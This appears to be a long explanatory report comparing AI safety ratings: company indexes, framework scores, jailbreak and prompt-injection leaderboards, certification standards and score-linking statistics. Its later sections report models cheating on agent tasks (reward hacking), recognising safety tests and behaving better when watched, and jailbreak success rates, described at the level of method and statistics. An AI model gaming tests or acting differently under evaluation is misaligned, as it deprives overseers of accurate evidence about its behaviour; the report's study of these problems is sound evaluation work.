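The institute's staff gather public evidence and send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets, one for each domain, and pass them to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Each expert grades only the domains that fit their expertise, and gives each company one letter per domain rather than a mark for each indicator. The standards in the sheets are absolute, so all nine companies could get an A, or all could fail. The institute averages the experts'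 grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, but its influence on the overall score also depends on how many indicators share that domain. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up 1/60. A company's record on whistleblowers would then count 2.5 times as much as its openness about the instructions it gives its models.

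Small changes between editions are hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 2.28. Larger changes deserve more attention, such as xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of the change in scores may come from changes to the index.

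### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, looks at less evidence but scores it in more detail. Its first ratings, published in October 2024, used all the documents companies had made public. By July 2025 it was scoring only their safety frameworks, on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues describe this method in full in their study of twelve companies' frameworks. The figures below come from the study's March 2026 version. For the five companies in the index that SaferAI had also rated in July 2025, the study's scores are within two percentage points of the July 2025 scores. SaferAI updated its public ranking again in July 2026.

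The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scorers give a framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, then combine the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

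One criterion is whether a company has described the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because its framework names the catastrophic outcomes Meta is trying to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. One researcher initially scored three dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency.

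Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Their discussion gives 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's score of 28% for risk analysis instead of the 39% that the combined best practices would earn. On either figure, companies could improve greatly by copying one another, but nearly half the available credit is for things that no company has fully committed to. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

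The criteria are deliberately aspirational, and companies earn credit for having a process whether or not it is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has removed a third of the risk or that its models are 34% safe.

### Five companies on both scales

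Only five companies appear in both 2026 schemes. The table ranks them against one another, leaving out the rest.

| Company | Index score | Index rank | Framework score | Framework rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 |

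Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The squared differences in the table add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)), or 0.9.

The correlation is high, but it is based on only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, five agree with the index at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time. Small changes in the scores would also change the result. The correlation would be exactly 1 if Google DeepMind had scored 22% rather than 20%, and 0.8 if OpenAI had scored 35% rather than 33%. The two schemes are also not independent. The institute's own reviewers do the grading, but it takes the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence.

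The index and the framework study disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. The index scores Google DeepMind 0.69 points higher than Meta, more than two steps on its letter scale, while the study scores Meta one percentage point higher. In the study, Meta gained credit for describing how particular threats could lead to harm and for having a way to add newly discovered dangers to its assessments. Google DeepMind scored better than Meta on treating risks. It also gained credit under risk analysis for tying its capability levels to a recognised security scale, but lost credit for discretionary wording.

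The index also covers much that isn't in a company's framework, including information sharing and current harms. Google DeepMind got a B− for information sharing and Meta got a D+. For current harms, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta got a D−, with one reviewer citing a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in scope, but scope can't explain all of it. In the index's safety frameworks domain, which follows SaferAI's own structure, the reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. They may have valued the link to security levels more than SaferAI's scorers did. They also had evidence up to June 2026, by which time Google DeepMind had replaced the version of its framework the study scored. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which factor mattered more.

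SaferAI's ratings show how much scores can depend on which documents the rater counts. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Between the two rounds, SaferAI stopped counting research papers and other documents outside the companies' frameworks, though Semafor reported both rounds as the same analysis. Meta's rise was probably partly real, because it had published a new framework, but the narrower scope would also have hurt Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of research.

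### Weakened promises to pause

The index's most widely reported finding in July 2026 was its reviewers' conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

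Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI describes it, pledged unconditionally to pause if the company lacked adequate protections. That pledge lasted until the February 2026 revision. Other companies had started weakening their commitments earlier. OpenAI's current framework, which the reviewers criticised for letting its requirements vary with competitors' behaviour, dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind first allowed itself to weigh its risks against those of competitors in its September 2025 revision, which also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function".

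Some revisions may reflect learning. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, and that Anthropic, unlike some others, explained its reasons at length. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said earlier that year he would support a pause. But all three wanted other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first.

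Neither scheme's totals reflect these changes well. One index reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's framework grade rose from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026. Reviewers gave the new version credit for its detail and its provision for outside reviews, which evidently outweighed the loss of the pledge.

The framework study scored Anthropic's previous policy, so Anthropic's 34% includes half marks for committing to halt development. If that criterion has average weight, losing all credit for it would lower the score by 50 ÷ 65, or about 0.8 percentage points. The score for that criterion is therefore more useful than the total to a reader who cares mainly about whether a company will stop.

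### Objections to the grades

Critics can object that these schemes grade documents instead of behaviour, which the framework study does deliberately. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once, and that counting every publication would favour companies that publish more. They accept that a careful company with a thin framework will score too low and that a company that breaks its promises will score too high. xAI broke a promise in its framework when it released its Grok 4 model without an accompanying report on test results.

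The index's reviewers also examine companies' conduct, and they find that it often differs from policy. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Still, the institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough to judge. The survey doesn't solve this problem, because companies choose whether to answer and what to include.

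Reviewers also have a lot of discretion. When companies had published nothing about whistleblowers, some index reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation either. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. It could show how much reviewers disagree by publishing the spread of grades in each domain, without naming them.

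SaferAI's checklist reduces this discretion but doesn't remove it. Raising a framework from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" adds 25 points on one criterion, or about 0.4 points to the total at average weight. Three such decisions would add more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. The scorers discussed their results until few disagreements remained, which improves consistency but means their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Their better defence is that they published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the passages each score is based on.

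Weighting matters most when companies' scores are close. In the framework study, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks but lower on risk treatment and governance. Halving the weight of governance would put OpenAI first, with about 33% to Anthropic's 32%. Doubling the weight of risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

The ranking at the top of the index depends less on how the domains are weighted. Google DeepMind's letter grade is higher than Meta's in all six domains, so no choice of weights would reverse their order. Lower down, xAI ranks below Z.ai entirely because of its F in the current harms domain, which it got after reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors. In the other five domains, xAI's grades are at least as high as Z.ai's.

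An average can also make a serious problem look minor. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) observes that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, was also answering questions about whether its technology had helped target a girls' school in Iran. Its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. The reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", but its B− for current harms was still the best grade in that domain. Four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmark scores.

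In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement attacking the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. The index doesn't contradict the statement. It ranked Anthropic first among nine companies, but a company can rank first and still be unsafe, and the index gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety.

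The raters also have their own policy aims. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and one of its indicators covers how companies engage with safety legislation. Another is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

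The institute responds that independent experts with no conflicts of interest do all the grading. But it chooses the experts and the indicators, and some of the experts campaign for regulation themselves. The superintelligence indicator probably has little direct effect on the grades. If all indicators in the domain have equal weight, moving from F to A+ on this one would add about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60) to a company's overall score. That is too little to change the order of the leading companies, but enough to raise OpenAI from a C back to a C+.

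SaferAI has a more direct conflict, because it helped write the G42 framework that came third in SaferAI's own study. G42 scored 90% for its internal risk committee, while ten of the other eleven companies scored zero. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally fit SaferAI's criteria, whether or not G42 manages risk better than Microsoft or Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and readers can use their published reasoning to rescore G42.

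## Test scores and certificates from testing firms, vendors and auditors

A buyer choosing a chatbot usually needs to know about the product rather than its maker. Testing firms give a model a set of requests or tasks and count how often it fails, but each of the main schemes counts a different kind of failure.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), dated 1 December, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced in July the nonprofit research group's ranking of models by what it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on 2 December that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models,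 which anyone can download and run, did worst. The tracker is probably the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a firm that tests models for developers.

Two older schemes are aimed more at general users. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat systems with a benchmark called AILuminate. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises parents, rates AI products for children and teenagers.

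| Scheme | Test set | Scoring rule | Cut points | Who runs it and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index (December 2026) | Four public tests and one of the firm's own | Mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals | None | A commercial benchmarking firm, with NVIDIA and Microsoft among its partners |
| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026) | 360 harmful requests and 1,500 attacks | Estimated cost of finding one attack that works across a whole area of harm | An attack counts if it works on at least 75% of an area's requests | A nonprofit |
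| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | 17 benchmarks with private items | A separate failure rate for each benchmark | None | A firm that sells evaluations to developers |
| AILuminate, version 1.0 | Written prompts in 12 categories of hazard | Share of responses that break a written standard | Five grades, mostly multiples of a reference rate | A nonprofit consortium that its members fund |
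| Common Sense Media's AI ratings | Hands-on trials of finished products | Expert judgement | Five levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk | A nonprofit with income from donors, grants and business partners |

### Refusing too little or too much

Artificial Analysis tests models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, because a model that refused every request would never give a dangerous answer but would be useless. It averages the two results, giving more weight to refusals.

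Weighting can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 98%. With equal weights, the second model leads by 91.5 to 87.5. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, the first leads by about 91 to 88. The order changes when refusals make up about 64% of the score.

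The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and help with weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends on context. A company therefore can't use the score to judge whether an assistant might leak customer records.

Testers must also decide how to count requests that a provider's filter blocks before they reach the model. Scale Labs, whose FORTRESS test is the basis for one part of the index, gives a blocked harmful request a harm score of zero, the best possible. Ubicloud, a cloud company with its own safety score out of 100, leaves blocked requests out of the calculation and reports them separately.

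Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 20 of the 40 that get through. The refusal rate is 80% if blocks count as refusals, but 50% if blocked requests are left out. The first figure is more useful to a customer of that provider, and the second to someone who plans to run the model without the filter. Scale Labs' rule doesn't count blocked harmless requests as refusals, so a model whose filter blocked everything would get a perfect score on both halves of the test. Artificial Analysis uses an adapted version of the test, which may treat blocks differently.

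### The cost of defeating safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI arrives at a dollar figure. The team wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical and would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, while the rest have an openly harmful aim. The team then broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

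A jailbreak is "universal" in an area if it produces a usable answer to at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tried each attack on a small sample of requests first and continued only if it worked at least half the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
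|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be zero, but it could also plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, in which case an attacker would need about 330 tries on average. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

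Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so four of the seven models that FAR.AI tried tie at the top of the test's scale. Attacks that adapt to a model's responses might separate them, but Timm and colleagues left these attacks out of the first version because they cost much more to run.

The 75% cut point is also stricter in practice, because the automated judge that decided whether each attack had worked missed some successes. In the team's check against human verdicts on 600 responses, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed about a third of successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, since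 the team found ten universal biological jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 has none deserves some caution. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the ranking because the judge's error rates were similar across models.

The ranking measures safeguards rather than danger. The judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. FAR.AI also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the classifiers on that model still block some benign uses as a precaution. If the Artificial Analysis test requests triggered those classifiers, the model's score would fall on that index but not on FAR.AI's leaderboard. FAR.AI has turned its set of attacks into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards.

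### Average failures and worst cases

Gray Swan reports a separate failure rate for each benchmark instead of combining them. For weapons, it gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. For agents, one measure is "reward hacking", the share of runs in which the agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model, with date of report | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
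|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November 2026) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (18 November 2026) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Models differ much more in how often they cheat than in how often their weapons safeguards break. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, while its biological safeguards broke about twice as often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

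These rates are averages, whereas FAR.AI looks for the worst case, and the two approaches can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on each of two models. On the first model, one attack works on 90% of requests and the others never work, so the average success rate is 0.09%. On the second, every attack works on 5% of requests. The second model's average is more than fifty times as high, but only the first has a universal jailbreak. The average is a fair guide to what happens when someone tries one attack picked at random, but organised attackers will look for the one that works, and may share it.

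Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models and can adapt as they go. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, the lowest rate of 24 models. The highest was 11.4%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about three successes.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations that they can cite in their model reports, and Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models do best in the table above and may well deserve to, but outsiders can't easily check because Gray Swan keeps its test items private. It has good reason to keep them out of training data, since developers who had the items could tune models to the test, as some manufacturers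 have done with energy tests.

### Grades for general users

For AILuminate, MLCommons sends a system a large set of prompts and uses specialised evaluator models to identify responses that violate its written standard. It converts the rate of violations into a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each hazard.

Most of the grades are relative to a reference rate, which comes from two systems that were openly accessible when MLCommons built the benchmark. In version 1.0, a system is Very Good if its rate of violations is below half the reference rate, Good if it is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, Fair if it is above that but no more than three times the reference rate, and Poor if it is higher. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, which is fewer than one violation in 1,000 responses.

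A relative grade depends as much on the reference systems as on the system being graded. If the reference systems violate the standard in 4% of responses, a system that does so in 1.8% is Very Good. If MLCommons replaced them with systems that had a 1% rate, the same system would drop to Fair. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade means risk comparable to or lower than that of the reference models, not an absence of risk. It also lists its use of single, artificial prompts as a limitation, because a system that handles one harmful request well may still violate the standard over a long conversation.

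The grades also describe behaviour under normal use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark, version 0.5, to measure this drop. A parent concerned about accidental exposure can reasonably rely on the ordinary grade, but a bank that expects attacks should look at the result under attack.

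Common Sense Media rates products for a particular audience. Its reviewers use the finished product, often through accounts set up for a teenager, and assign it one of five risk levels. By September 2025, it had rated Meta AI unacceptable, Google's versions of Gemini for under-13s and teenagers high risk, and ChatGPT moderate risk. It rated Claude, which is only for adults, minimal risk. These levels are judgements rather than failure rates, and they reflect features such as parental controls, which a test of the underlying model would miss. Two products built on the same model could therefore deserve different ratings. Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI since January 2024, so it too has a tie to a company whose products it rates.

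### Scores from companies that sell protection

Security vendors publish rankings partly to advertise their services. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives two scores. CASI measures how well a model resists common jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. ARS measures resistance in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. F5 publishes its scores and explains its method, but the attacks come from its commercial testing product. A company that sells protection benefits if models look vulnerable, though that gives it little reason to favour one developer over another.

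F5 uses its ranking to argue that security has not kept pace with capability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came fourth of 31 models on capability but 24th on CASI.

CL Security Labs, a smaller vendor, publishes a ranking of more than 310 models, with the number of attacks on each and the share that succeeded. The public ranking is difficult to interpret because the company shares detailed results on agents and images only under a confidentiality agreement and withholds the data behind its claim that judges from three vendors validated the results. For Qwen3.5-397B, 1.9% of 422 attacks succeeded, compared with 4.3% of 230 for GLM-5. Even if both models faced random samples of the same attacks, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 1% to 4% and 2% to 8%. If GLM-5 faced a different mix of attacks, the comparison could be even less reliable.

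Cisco, which publishes a leaderboard, proposes that developers release attack success rates for each family of attack with every new model. These rates would help buyers more than another total score, because buyers could look up the attacks they expect to face. Cisco also suggests a manual review whenever a model's results differ by more than 15 percentage points between two test regimes.

### One model in four schemes

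GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much a model's place depends on the property measured.

| Scheme | Property measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's evaluation | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Highly capable |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Resistance to reusable jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks, level with the best |
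| F5's CASI | Resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injection | 65.35 out of 100, well below the leaders |
| AI Safety Index (July 2026) | OpenAI's conduct as a company | C, second of nine companies |

Timm and colleagues cite the institute's evaluation as evidence that models have become highly capable in cybersecurity. FAR.AI's result concerns the safeguards around that ability, so it doesn't contradict their claim.

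FAR.AI and F5 both measure resistance to attack, and their results appear to conflict, but their tests differ in scope. FAR.AI's requests concern only weapons and hacking, the areas where developers have invested most in safeguards, and it counts only attacks that work on most of an area's requests. F5 includes prompt injection and a wider range of forbidden outputs. A model with excellent filters for biology and ordinary protection elsewhere would do well on FAR.AI's test and poorly on F5's. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's results, though differences in date and settings may also have contributed.

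The most useful score depends on what the reader is trying to prevent. OpenAI's C grade is of little use to either a government official worried about bioterrorism or a company that wants to connect GPT-5.5 to its email. The official should give more weight to FAR.AI's result. The company would learn more from F5's, because it is more likely to face a hidden instruction in a message.

### What an auditor's certificate asserts

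To issue a certificate, an auditor examines a company or product and states that it met a written standard within a certain scope at a certain time. A certificate usually has no levels above a pass, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its development or use of AI. The organisation must assess the AI's risks and its effects on people, decide how to respond, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, but the organisation may omit some if it justifies doing so. Certificates normally last three years, with annual checks.

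The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a model. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it has a working process for applying them. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate. It could hold the same certificate whether 1% or 10% of jailbreak attempts on Claude succeeded, provided it followed its procedures. The certificate is still useful to a customer who wants evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and that problems get recorded.

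AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, introduced it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, produces harmful output or takes actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. The standard is also revised quarterly, so certificates from different periods may be based on different requirements.

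The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. This gives it a reason to be strict, since lenient certification would lead to more claims. However, it also wants companies to adopt the standard, and they may prefer one that is easy to pass. Which incentive is stronger depends partly on how much of the insured loss the company itself bears.

Under both standards, the company seeking the certificate pays for the audit, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. An agent that barely meets a requirement gets the same certificate as one that easily exceeds it, so a buyer comparing two certified agents also needs their test reports. Some researchers want auditors to have deep access to developers' non-public information, and there are proposals for governments to license the auditors.

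### When the tested model isn't the product

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, filters, instructions and tools. Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous requests about biology or hacking. Vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Mythos 5.1, which makes sense for a capability tier because safeguards could hide what the model can do. A reader who applied the results to Fable 5.1 would overestimate how much help with dangerous requests an ordinary user could get from it.

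Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cyber evaluations run on models without the cyber safeguards that ship with released products, and calls this standard practice. A high score on such a test is evidence of the model's ability, but it gives a buyer little information about whether the released product would use that ability to help an attacker.

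The Artificial Analysis index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers is realistic for misuse, because someone who downloads a model can remove any filter. It is less realistic for a hospital that runs the same model behind a good filter. If the open-weight model scores below a closed one, the hospital can't tell how much of the gap its filter would close.

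FAR.AI's test also differs from deployment because it doesn't give the model tools or let it act as an agent. It sends requests through developers' programming interfaces and scores the text that comes back. A model that refuses to describe an attack in a chat might still carry out a harmful step during a long task. FAR.AI's leaderboard was not designed to detect this, and Gray Swan's agent benchmarks are a better source of evidence on it.

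### Models that recognise tests

Even an exact copy of the deployed product may behave differently if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's audits, which use tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

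*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (recognizing that they are being tested) to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used the prompt change most likely to have an effect, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

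If the effect is real, it could badly distort a score. Suppose a model recognises 60% of a benchmark's tasks as tests, and cheats on 7% of those and 34% of the rest. The measured cheating rate would be about 18%, roughly half the 34% rate in ordinary use.

By contrast, all six models in an OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), covered situations where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the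 purpose.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also disclosed what the benchmark was measuring, so the model may have responded to the test's purpose rather than to the fact that it was being tested. If so, a model that guesses the purpose correctly will look safer than it is, and one that guesses wrongly may look less safe. Raters therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the error could differ between two models on the same test and change their ranking.

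Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

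The problem affects how to read some of the best recent results. On 6 December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra fits that report. The models may have become more honest, better at recognising when someone is checking, or both. Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would help separate these explanations. Developers hold most of those records, so outside raters would need their cooperation.

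## When one scale can be translated into another

A buyer who knows GPT-5.5's score on F5's ranking might want to predict its score on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Educational testers have faced this kind of problem since the First World War, when the US Army used several versions of its intelligence test to prevent cheating, and examiners had to decide whether scores on different versions were interchangeable. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, warned that when two tests are too different, the rule for converting scores can change from one group of test takers to another. The same theory applies to AI models, so a conversion that works for chatbots with strong filters may fail for models that anyone can download.

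### Equating, concordance and prediction

Equating, the strictest mapping, makes scores on two versions of a test interchangeable by correcting for unintended differences in difficulty. If the spring version of an exam is three points harder than the autumn version, the examiners add three points to each spring score, and a university can then ignore which version an applicant took.

Concordance matches scores on different tests that have similar uses, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college admission exams. The usual method pairs scores with the same percentile rank. If 90% of AI models score below 72 on one safety test, and 90% of the same models score below 41 on another, a concordance table lists 72 next to 41. The two scores rank equally high within that group of models, but they may not reflect the same level of safety.

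Prediction gives the best estimate of a score on one test from a score on another. The tests do not have to measure similar things, as long as their scores are correlated.

Concordance and prediction both have a simple linear form. Let x be a score on the first test and y the matching score on the second. Each test has an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and r is the correlation between the tests.

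- Concordance: y = μ₂ + (σ₂ ÷ σ₁) × (x − μ₁)
- Prediction: y = μ₂ + r × (σ₂ ÷ σ₁) × (x − μ₁)

Suppose the first test has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the second has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between them is 0.6. A model scores 90 on the first test, two standard deviations above average. Concordance matches this with 90 on the second test, also two standard deviations above average. Prediction gives only 50 + 0.6 × 2 × 20 = 74, because a very high score usually comes partly from luck or from a strength that only the first test measures. Predicting in the other direction doesn't return the original 90, since a model that scores 74 on the second test has a predicted score of about 77 on the first. Holland notes that statisticians have known about this asymmetry since the nineteenth century.

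A concordance table can be produced from any two sets of scores. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes that even two sets of random numbers can be aligned, though the resulting table would have no predictive value. He cites a recommendation to produce concordances only for tests with a correlation of at least 0.866. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other, since 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5. The rank correlation of 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's framework scores appears to meet this threshold, but five companies are too few to support a table.

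### The five conditions for equating

Dorans and Holland give five conditions for equating two tests. The first is that both tests measure the same thing, or "construct". A written driving test and a road test both concern driving but measure different things, so no adjustment for difficulty would turn a score on one into a score on the other.

The tests must also be equally reliable, meaning equally consistent when repeated. Suppose a model refuses 85% of harmful requests in the long run, and the pass mark is 90%. It would almost never pass a test with 1,000 independent requests, but on a test with 20, where passing takes 18 refusals, it would pass by luck about 40% of the time. Moses adds that reliability should be high as well as equal, because precise scores make the other conditions easier to meet.

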